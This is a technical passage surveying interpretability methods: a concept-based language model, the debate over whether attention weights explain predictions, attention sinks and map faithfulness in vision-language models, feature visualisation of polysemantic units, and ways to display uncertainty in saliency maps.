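Part of the problem is that people choose the terms of an explanation after training, and nothing in training led the network to organise information in those terms. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose choosing the terms first. They compiled more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained a language model called Steerling-8B to use them. Near the output, the model's information passes through a layer where the logit of each possible word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder for everything the list leaves out. The model also encounters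 missing words during training, so a method that removes words has a baseline already familiar to the model.

The loss in performance appears moderate. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

This is a promising way to reduce some of the multiplicity. It fixes the units of explanation and the baseline, which otherwise account for many disagreements between methods. It also rules out conflicting interpretations of the same activations, at least for the concepts on the list. But another team might compile a different list, and two models trained with the same list could still attribute the same word to different concepts, just as ResNet18 networks trained on the same photographs highlight different pixels. Their disagreement would at least be easier to interpret, because both explanations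 would use the same terms. An image classifier would need a comparable list of visual concepts, and the hospital would have to replace the network it has already installed.

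## What attention maps leave open

Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values are calculations that people apply to a trained network, so someone has to choose among them. Attention weights seem to avoid this choice because the network computes them while producing its output, and an attention map only displays them. The weights are also the same each time the network processes the same input, which removes one source of variation. But researchers have disagreed since 2019 about what these weights show about the output.

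### Inside one attention head

In a transformer, each position in the input, such as a word or an image patch, has a list of numbers called its embedding. An attention head multiplies every embedding by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

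$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

where $d_q$ is the length of a query. The softmax acts on each row separately, so the weights in a row of $A$ are positive and sum to one. An attention map shows $A$, or one row of it, and leaves out $V$.

Suppose one row gives three patches weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 0, 5 and 10. The output is $0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$. The first patch is the brightest on the map, but it adds nothing to the sum. The other two add 1 each, although one has twice the weight of the other.

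The first patch still lowers the output by taking weight from the other two. Masking it makes the softmax divide its weight between them, so their weights become 0.67 and 0.33 and the output rises to 6.7. So even with one head and three patches, the weights, the terms of the sum and a masking test rank the patches differently.

A map of one head also leaves out the rest of the network. Another learned matrix transforms the head's output before the layer adds it to the outputs of the other heads, so a head with a very sharp map may contribute little to the total. A residual connection passes each embedding on unchanged, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately.

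After the first layer, a position holds information about other words or patches as well as its own. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that BERT, a language model, mixes a lot of context into each embedding as it passes through the layers, although the original word usually remains the largest single contributor. If the word "dog" is bright in a late layer's map, the head drew on the position where "dog" started, which may by then hold information about the whole sentence.

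### Combining heads and layers

Most attention maps combine several heads, often by taking the mean. The mean can show a pattern that no head has. If one head gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 for both. The mean also counts every head equally, including any whose values are close to zero.

A few heads can account for most of what an attention map averaged over all heads shows. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) presents examples in which a vision-language model has to find a described object. The object stands out in the mean of all the heads and in the mean of 20 selected heads, but largely disappears from the mean of the rest. When those 20 heads were masked, the model drew its box in the wrong place. For this task, the mean of the 20 heads is probably the more informative map, but selecting them required a separate analysis.

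Attention rollout also depends on a chosen assumption, usually that half of a position's information comes through the residual connection and half through attention. Suppose a class token puts all its attention on patch A in the first layer and on patch B in the second, while each patch attends only to itself. The table shows how the result changes if the residual share is 90% instead. It also includes attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow between a patch and the class token.

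| Summary of the same attention weights | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, 50% residual | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rollout, 90% residual | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Flow, 50% residual, each patch calculated separately | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The usual method makes B look twice as important as A, but the other two summaries make them look equal or nearly so. The actual balance between the residual connection and attention depends on the sizes of their vectors, which the rollout formula leaves out.

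### Different weights, same prediction

In 2019, many text classifiers used an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the attention weights in these classifiers show which words are responsible for a prediction. They reasoned that if the weights do, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions.

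"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights in text classifiers agree with gradient-based measures of word importance, and whether different weights would change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, and on posts about hockey and baseball it was only about 0.1. When an encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, both correlations rose to about 0.65. This supports the paper's explanation that an LSTM mixes information from the whole text into its state at each word, so a weight on one word's state does not refer to that word alone.

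Jain and Wallace then kept a trained network's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the network's output was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Other weights, which highlighted "was", gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the model's output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. In most datasets, many examples came close to this maximum. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them indicate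 the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, which seems too strong. Each could be sufficient, like the alarm's two smoke detectors, and the LSTM's state at "was" may contain information about "waste". They acknowledged that a prediction might have several plausible explanations. Still, their experiment shows that the network would have made the same prediction with its attention elsewhere, which a reader of the original map would not expect.

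### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network's attention weights cannot vary freely, because a trained component computes them. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and found new weights for each text separately. The network reduces the average film review, which has 179 tokens, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights produce that number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

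They first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions with equal weights on every word. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts. They dropped those sets because attention cannot explain much in a network that does just as well without it. For the remaining four, they also tested whether the learned weights would help a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

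| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

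To address the objection about free weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversary in the last column, a second LSTM with one set of parameters for all the texts, to match the first LSTM's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one adversary had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum, and an F1 score of 0.905. So a trained attention component can produce very different weights with almost the same predictions, as they conceded.

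"Attention is not not Explanation" puts more emphasis on the finding that the adversary's weights were usually much less helpful to the simple network than the original weights. This is good evidence that ordinary training finds words that matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the adversary's weights may describe its own computation accurately and still be useless to another network.

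They also trained eight LSTMs from different random seeds to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The weights stayed similar for single sentences, but varied so much for records of patients without diabetes that the differences Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both reject the idea that a map of attention weights is the only true account of a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention correlates poorly with other measures of importance. Later findings are mixed. According to Chaszczewicz, Serrano and Smith found that removing inputs with high gradients flips a decision more easily than removing inputs with high attention, while Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention explains more in other kinds of language tasks.

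### Counting the alternatives

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights by experiment. Brunner and colleagues proved that, for long enough inputs, there must be alternative weights that leave a head's output exactly the same. The head contributes $AT$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $T$ contains the values after the head's output matrix has transformed them, with one row per position. The input has $d_s$ positions, and each value has length $d_v$.

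Take a text of 128 tokens and values of length 64. The 128 rows of $T$ then span at most 64 dimensions. If $a$ is one position's row of weights, a change $\tilde a$ leaves the output the same when $\tilde a T = 0$. This amounts to at most 64 independent equations in 128 unknowns, so at least 64 independent directions of change are free. The new weights must also sum to one, so the changes must sum to zero. This adds one more equation and leaves at least

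$$d_s - d_v - 1 = 128 - 64 - 1 = 63$$

free directions.

The weights must not become negative either. Since the softmax makes every weight greater than zero, a small enough step in any free direction is safe. The largest allowed multiple of $\tilde a$ is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\,\tilde a_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{-\tilde a_i}$$

If one position has nearly all the weight, the others have little to lose and the alternatives may all look much like the original.

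The weights on the three patches with values 0, 5 and 10 have one free direction, because $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. Adding the same amount to the first and third weights and subtracting twice that amount from the second changes neither the sum of the weights nor the output. The original weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 could therefore become 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, or 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, and the output would still be 2. The second patch is six times as bright as the third in the first of these maps, and dimmer in the other.

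Image inputs easily exceed the required length. A vision transformer that divides a photograph into 14 by 14 patches has 197 positions, including the class token. If the value vectors have length 64, each head's attention weights can change in at least 132 independent directions without changing the head's output.

### Queries and keys

The proof concerns what someone could infer from a head's output alone. Anyone who has the network can also calculate its queries and keys, which determine the weights exactly. The 63 free directions are therefore not different things the network might have done with that text. It remains unclear how much of the attention pattern matters to the output.

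Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which isolates the part of the weights that affects the output by removing every component that $T$ maps to zero. All three sets of weights in the example have the same effective attention: 0, 0.08 and 0.16. In BERT, the correlation between raw and effective attention fell as texts got longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaks at the marker that separates sentences, and this peak disappeared from effective attention.

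Effective attention helps find parts of a map that make no difference to a head's sum, but its weights can be negative and need not sum to one. It also gives the first patch in the example a score of 0, although masking that patch would more than triple the output. The formula omits the softmax, so it does not capture how positions compete for weight.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, wanted scores that people could still read as shares. Their "efficient attention" removes only the components that affect neither the output nor the sum of the weights. In the example, all three sets of weights reduce to 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. They report that the original and adversarial weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's setup had the same efficient attention, up to numerical precision, and that substituting a different efficient attention changed the predictions.

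They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but this is false in general. If the three patches have weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, their efficient attention is 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. These numbers still sum to one and give the correct output of 0.75, but a share of −9% is hard to interpret.

Efficient attention also involves a convention. Among all the rows of numbers that sum to one and give the same output, it selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. This is a reasonable choice, but nothing in the network makes that row the correct one.

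### Why raw weights are not Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, which divide credit fairly, unless every position receives the same attention. Shapley values add up to the total payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention, and each position's value would have to be the attention it receives. Each position also distributes weights that sum to one, so adding it to any group of positions raises the total by exactly 1, which makes its Shapley value 1. If three positions receive 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, these amounts therefore cannot be their Shapley values. The same argument also applies to attention rollout.

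The proof assumes that when some positions are absent, the others redistribute their attention so that it still sums to one. The assumption is natural because masking works this way. Without it, each position would add the attention it receives in the full network, and raw weights would trivially be Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's positive result, that attention flow gives Shapley values within one layer, relies on a payoff without redistribution, because they calculate the flow only once, for the full network. They note that the payoff is then the total flow, which does not measure whether a prediction is correct. It isn't a class score either, so the result does not show that attention flow divides the credit for "greyhound".

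### Attention sinks in images

In recent vision-language models, some patches that appear bright on an attention map hardly matter. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studies visual attention sinks, which it defines as image patches outside the object in question that receive at least 100 times the attention they would if attention were spread equally. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four such patches per image received 66% of the attention on the image.

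Language models often have a text sink, a piece of text that absorbs attention regardless of its content and whose value vector is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of visual sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. When they edited the keys to remove this similarity, the attention returned to the text sink. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most attended patch was never on the queried object before the edit and was on it for 47% of the images afterward, but 99% of the model's answers stayed the same.

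This is similar to what Jain and Wallace found, but in a much more modern network. The raw map accurately shows the model's attention weights, while the edited map comes from a slightly different model that gives almost the same answers. The edited map is probably better for finding which part of the image the answer came from. In the Gemma 4 family, however, the sinks have values of ordinary size, and the same edit changed up to 22% of the answers while leaving the sinks largely in place.

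### Correct answers and faithful maps

Contrary to a common assumption, how concentrated a model's attention was on one region was almost uncorrelated with whether its answer was right in tests of LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention over heads and over the words of the answer, then counted how many separate regions contained the most attended patches. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between this count and whether the answer was correct was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036). For a measure of how widely the attention was spread, the correlation was −0.012.

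In one example, PaliGemma wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, even though its attention was concentrated in a single region.

Attention maps contain some information about correctness. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of a model could tell which of two answers was correct 72.5% of the time. One trained on the model's internal state at a single layer was right 95.6% of the time. The three models tested are small and fairly old, so the figures may differ for current ones.

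When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. So the attended patches can affect the answers even though the shape of the map does not predict whether the answers are right.

These results are compatible because whether a map is faithful is a separate question from whether it predicts correctness. Suppose a model always bases its answer on one small region, and its map always shows that region. The map is perfectly faithful, but it is equally sharp for right and wrong answers, so it can't help distinguish them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, the heatmaps distinguished right answers from wrong ones but were never faithful. The correlation of 0.001 is a good reason not to use sharpness as a sign of reliability, but it is not evidence that attention maps are unfaithful.

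Other work also distinguishes what a model attends to from what it concludes. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models often attend to the right evidence but fail to use it in their answers. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that hallucinated objects receive as much attention as real ones in the middle and later layers.

Masking is closer to a test of faithfulness, but it needs a control, because covering 30% of a photograph at random could also lower accuracy. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes this control for its model's component that selects image regions. Masking the regions with the most attention lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This is strong evidence that this model's map is faithful, though the result may not hold for models built differently.

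According to *AnswerMap* (2026), Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* that the faithfulness of visual attention varies with the input. In one common pattern, no single attended region is necessary for the answer, which could happen when an image contains two copies of the same evidence.

### Asking about strips of the image

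*AnswerMap* proposes a map that does not use attention at all. The method cuts an image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands and shows each band to the model by itself, with a yes/no question about whether the queried object is in it. The model's probabilities of "yes" for row $i$ and column $j$ are then multiplied to score the cell where they cross:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

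An 8 by 8 map takes 16 questions, compared with 65 model runs for occlusion on the same grid. The method needs only the probabilities of the answer's first word, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-6-sol, whose attention weights outsiders cannot see.

The researchers ran two tests on Qwen3-VL-4B. In the first, they asked the model to point at an object and checked whether the map was bright there. The map ranked the chosen cell above a random one 82% of the time. The best attention layer did so 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In the second, they covered the eight highest-scoring cells and counted how many correct answers about text in images changed.

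| Map | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about bands | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% |
| Random region | 8.2% |

The choice of attention summary made a large difference here, since rollout did barely better than a random region. The low scores do not show that every attention map would fail, because all three maps used raw weights with the attention sinks left in, and the best layer of the larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63% on the pointing test. The lead over occlusion in the second test also shrank to less than one percentage point on the three other models.

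The new map shows where the model recognises the queried object when it sees only a strip of the image. The model may have used different parts when it saw the whole image. The map also depends on the number of strips, because thin strips leave too little context for the model to recognise anything. With 40 strips in each direction, the map's agreement with the model's pointing almost vanished.

Multiplying row probabilities by column probabilities can also highlight regions that contain no object. If the query matches one object at the top left and another at the bottom right, the rows and columns containing them might each get a "yes" probability of 0.9. All four intersections then score 0.81, so the two empty corners look as important as the two objects.

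## What synthesised images of a unit leave out

The unit in a feature visualisation may be a single neuron or a channel (one of a convolutional layer's feature maps). One image can rarely show everything that activates the unit.

### One peak among many

The usual method, activation maximisation, looks for an image that activates the unit strongly without looking too unnatural. In the formulation of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, with the weight of the penalty written separately as $\lambda$, the goal is

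$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's activation and $R(x)$ is the penalty for unnatural features.

The weight of the penalty can determine what the image shows. Suppose a unit responds to both clocks and cauliflowers. The best clock image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 4, and the best cauliflower image has an activation of 9 and a penalty of 2. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the clock image scores higher, at 9.2 to 8.6, but with $\lambda = 1$, the cauliflower image scores higher, at 7 to 6. The kind of penalty also affects the image. According to *Feature Visualization*, penalties on fine-grained noise also suppress genuine edges. Some researchers instead use a second network trained to generate realistic images. The results look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

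The starting image matters because the procedure climbs towards a nearby peak. Nguyen and colleagues started from blends of two photographs of ostriches, one of heads against a blue sky and the other of birds on a grassy plain. The result usually resembled one type of photograph or the other rather than a mixture. But the procedure can reach some peaks from distant starting images. When it started from an image of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it produced a whole pepper. For one hidden unit, it turned images of a photocopier and a truck into a yellow dog.

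Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Erhan and colleagues, in which different random starts usually led to the same image. This is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing. If 95% of random starts lead to one peak, ten starts will all lead there about 60% of the time, however many other peaks exist.

A less obvious influence on the image is parameterisation, the choice of which numbers the procedure adjusts. Instead of pixels, it can adjust the strengths of wave patterns that add up to the image. This leaves the activation peaks where they are but changes which direction is steepest, and so possibly which peak the procedure reaches. *Feature Visualization* reports quite different images after such a change, but leaves open whether the new parameterisation leads to other peaks or just speeds up the climb. Even after many steps the activation was still rising slowly,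 so a published image may show where someone stopped the procedure rather than a peak.

### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes one that responds to cat and fox faces and to car bodies. The clock and cauliflower unit is also a real example, which Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and reported in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. One explanation they discuss is that networks encode more concepts than they have channels, so some concepts share a channel. Sharing causes little confusion if the concepts rarely appear together, as with clocks and cauliflowers.

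A single synthesised image of a unit that detects both clocks and cauliflowers may show one of them or a blend. Let $c$ and $k$ measure how much an image resembles a clock and a cauliflower, and suppose the penalty keeps $c^2 + k^2$ at or below 1. If the activation is $\max(c, k)$, a pure clock or a pure cauliflower reaches 1 and an equal blend only 0.71, so the synthesised image shows one concept and leaves out the other. If the activation is $c + k$, the blend reaches 1.41 and the pure images only 1, so the synthesised image shows a combination that may never occur in a photograph. The image that Hesse and colleagues generated for a real channel of this kind contained parts of both.

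It can also be unclear whether a unit responds to several things or to one broad thing. Nguyen and colleagues generated an image that looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most also included whales and sharks, so the researchers suggested that it might detect "something underwater". Two other methods did not resolve this. Testing the unit on photographs of an empty seabed might help, but someone could know its response to every photograph and still have to choose between one broad description and a list of four things.

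*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) tries to measure polysemanticity by clustering the 50 image patches that most activate a unit. Part of its index depends on how clearly a model that links images to text can name each cluster. With a different text encoder, the scores for this part correlated with the originals at only about 0.21. The check that the clusters are real is also doubtful. It compares them with clusters in randomly rotated data, but rotation preserves all distances and so should leave the clusters unchanged.

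### Generating several images

One remedy is to optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* does this with a diversity term. For each image, it computes a table $G$ of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions, then penalises similarity between the tables:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A^i_{xy} A^j_{xy}, \qquad C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a \rVert\, \lVert G_b \rVert}$$

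Here $A^i$ is the $i$th feature map, and $a$ and $b$ are images. Because $G$ sums over all positions, moving a pattern to another corner barely counts as a difference.

The extra images can correct a wrong interpretation. In one case, a single image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. The diverse set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

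However, the diversity term rewards differences between images even when the unit responds to only one thing. $C$ is −2 for two images with identical tables and 0 for two with nothing in common. If the term has weight $w$, the procedure can therefore reduce the images' combined activation by up to $2w$ to make them different. *Feature Visualization* warns that this pressure can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

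Nguyen and colleagues get variety from photographs instead. For a class such as "bell pepper", their method takes about 1,300 training images, groups them into ten clusters according to the network's activations, and averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Each average serves as a starting image. The results for "bell pepper" include red, yellow and green peppers, and those for "movie theater" include both rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. The researchers chose to use ten clusters themselves, and describe finding the true number of types as an open problem.

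*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, rather than maximising the activation. The references, usually 50 of them, show a class or strongly activate a unit. For hidden units, the method also weights the activations by their relevance to the unit, which helps to keep out grass that happens to surround an animal. It can also group the references to make separate images for a polysemantic channel, such as one of a burrito and one of a dog's body.

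VITAL's images are easier to recognise, but they depend heavily on the references. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other things to each class's reference set, the share of images that a separate model recognised fell from 67% to 47%. The network under study still classified 99.9% of the images correctly. The network can therefore classify quite different images equally well, and the references help determine which one a reader sees.

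Hesse and colleagues change the network instead of the optimisation. They look for channels that matter to two classes and check whether the same channels in the previous layer activate them for both classes. In one channel that mattered to clocks and cauliflowers, the two patterns of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just below their threshold of 0.5. They therefore split the channel in two and removed from each half the connections that mainly serve the other class. A third channel subtracts the overlap between the two halves so that the network's output stays the same.

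They repeated this for every channel in the layer that fell below the threshold. On average, the half that matched the class in the photograph reached 114% or 125% of the original activation, depending on the class, while the other half was slightly negative. The split was imperfect, as faint cauliflower patterns remained in the image for the clock channel. It also depends on the threshold, because at 0.45 this channel would have counted as having a single meaning.

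### Raw channels and autoencoder features

Another way to separate mixed concepts is to visualise the components, or features, of a sparse autoencoder instead of a model's own channels. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared autoencoder features with raw channels in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model that generates images by gradually removing noise. They started each optimisation from an image the model had generated with the chosen channel or feature amplified, and repeated this with five random seeds.

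The raw channels mostly gave unclear images. One produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Another produced butterfly shapes at one stage of the noise removal, but at two later stages only noise that changed with the seed. Many autoencoder features gave more consistent results. One produced diagonal strokes with every seed and at every stage tested, and another produced a human figure at two of three stages. The photographs that activated the diagonal feature had no object or texture in common, so the synthetic images probably showed something that the photographs alone would not have.

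While the researchers were adjusting the method, one channel seemed to produce a house. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels when they used the same seed, so they concluded that it came from the seed.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye, and they used different penalties for channels and features. They also started each run from an image in which they had amplified the target, which could make the images from different seeds more alike. The amplification probably does not explain the diagonal strokes, because the starting images had no consistent diagonals.

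The autoencoder adds another source of variation, since retraining it might produce different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Even the true maximum reveals little about a unit's response to other images. Consider two units that each receive the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

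$$f(a,b) = 0.9a + 0.1b, \qquad g(a,b) = 0.1a + 0.9b$$

The units $f$ and $g$ both have a maximum of 1 when the pixels are white and a minimum of 0 when they are black, so perfect visualisations of them would be identical. But if only the first pixel is white, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved much more general results of this kind. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, and the activations they produce. If they guess that a new image's activation is halfway between those two values, they are never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the images guarantees a smaller error. Nor does any method guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees require strong additional knowledge, for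 example that the unit has a single input and its response is a straight line.

These are worst-case results, and real units may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested whether Inception-V1, an image classifier, processes synthetic images in the same way as photographs. For each class, they compared the activations for its feature visualisation with those for photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

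Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That may be too strong, because their comparison counts every unit in a layer equally. A synthetic cat with strange colours and no background could differ from photographs in most units and still activate the few that matter for "cat". But the result is a good reason not to use the image to infer what happens in earlier layers. They recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also showed that someone who can alter a network can make these images misrepresent its units while barely changing how it handles ordinary photographs, so an outside auditor should not rely on the images.

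### How well people predict a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can use synthesised images to predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw reference images for a channel of Inception-V1, which were either synthetic images or photographs with extreme activations. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

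| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. In the second experiment, which had 23 participants, showing eighteen images instead of one added 18 percentage points for photographs and only 7 for synthetic images. Experts did no better than other people.

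The reference photographs had an advantage because the new images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images, which seems fair. Each pair also contrasted a very strong activation with a very weak one, which made the test easier with both kinds of reference. Predictions would presumably be less accurate for photographs with similar activations.

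Newer synthetic images help people predict a unit's behaviour better than older ones do. Görgün and colleagues gave 42 people a test from Zimmermann and colleagues, in which participants predict how covering part of a photograph affects a unit. For nine hidden units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with the earlier method MACO, and 87% with the wave-based method from *Feature Visualization*. The researchers did not report a comparison with photographs, so it is unclear whether synthetic images now work as well. In their other study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images higher, but rating how well an image matches a class name measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

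### Separating the unit's variety from the optimiser's

When several images of one unit differ, the differences may come from the unit or from the procedure. Running the same seeds and settings on unrelated units, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski did with the house, helps distinguish the two.

| The pattern appears | For this unit only | For unrelated units too |
|---|---|---|
| With most seeds | The unit probably responds to it | The penalty or parameterisation probably produces it |
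| With one seed | It may be a less accessible peak, or noise | The starting image probably produces it |

An unclear synthesised image remains hard to interpret even when it activates a unit strongly. In the diffusion model, the unclear mixture of animal parts reached an activation of 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5, while the clear diagonal strokes reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4.

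A better test uses photographs that were not used to make the images. Suppose the synthesised images of a unit show cats, cars and isolated eyes, and its average activation for random photographs is 1. If its average activation is 6 for new photographs of cats, 5 for cars and 1.1 for close-ups of eyes, the unit responds to cats and cars, and the eyes are probably an artefact of the synthesis procedure. A researcher can cover the cars or paste them into other scenes to check whether the unit responds to the cars or to the roads beneath them.

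Gupta and Kumar tried a version of this with ten neurons. In photographs that strongly activated a neuron, they swapped the most activating patch for another. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation, while patches from another of the neuron's clusters lowered it. The drop is puzzling if the neuron responds to both clusters. Perhaps the surrounding image also matters, in which case the clusters are not independent triggers.

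Testing a unit on photographs can miss a pattern that is rare in the collection, so a negative result is less conclusive than a positive one. Such tests also cannot settle how many images a full account of the unit needs. They can show that a unit responds to red, yellow and green peppers, but someone still has to decide whether to count that as three responses or one.

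## Uncertainty within one image: colour, shading, opacity and blur

A bar chart can show uncertainty with error bars. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, explained a prediction about Californian housing with eight bars, one for each input feature. The length of each bar showed the feature's mean score across several versions of the network, and an error bar showed the standard deviation. A heatmap has no room for error bars because it already uses both dimensions of the page for location and colour for the score.

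A developer may have a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for the score at every pixel, for instance from retrained networks. One way to show both is to give each its own visual channel, a property of the image, such as opacity or blur, that can vary separately from the other. The other way is to combine the two numbers into one and colour the map by the result. Researchers have tested many channels on readers, but the experiments below used map symbols, lines, shaded maps and coloured dots, not saliency maps.

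### Intuitive signs of uncertainty

MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, asked 72 people with experience of maps to rate how logically sets of symbols represented uncertainty, from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical). Each set contained three versions of a point symbol, ordered from certain to uncertain, that differed in a single property. Fuzziness, lightness and distance from the centre averaged above 5, while transparency, size and arrangement averaged between 4 and 5. Saturation, the purity of a colour, averaged below 4, although cartographers had often recommended it for showing uncertainty.

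People found lightness a logical way to show uncertainty only when lighter meant less certain. Lightness is awkward to use this way in a heatmap that runs from white to red, where lighter already means less important.

MacEachren and colleagues tested symbols that showed only uncertainty. They left open which channels work best when a symbol must also show data, and whether their results extend from points to areas. Both questions matter for heatmaps, which show data across an area. People may also misread a sign they find logical. *Where Are You?*, a study of location displays like those on phones, points out that this approach merely assumes that signs which convey a sense of uncertainty also help people reason about it.

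### Opacity

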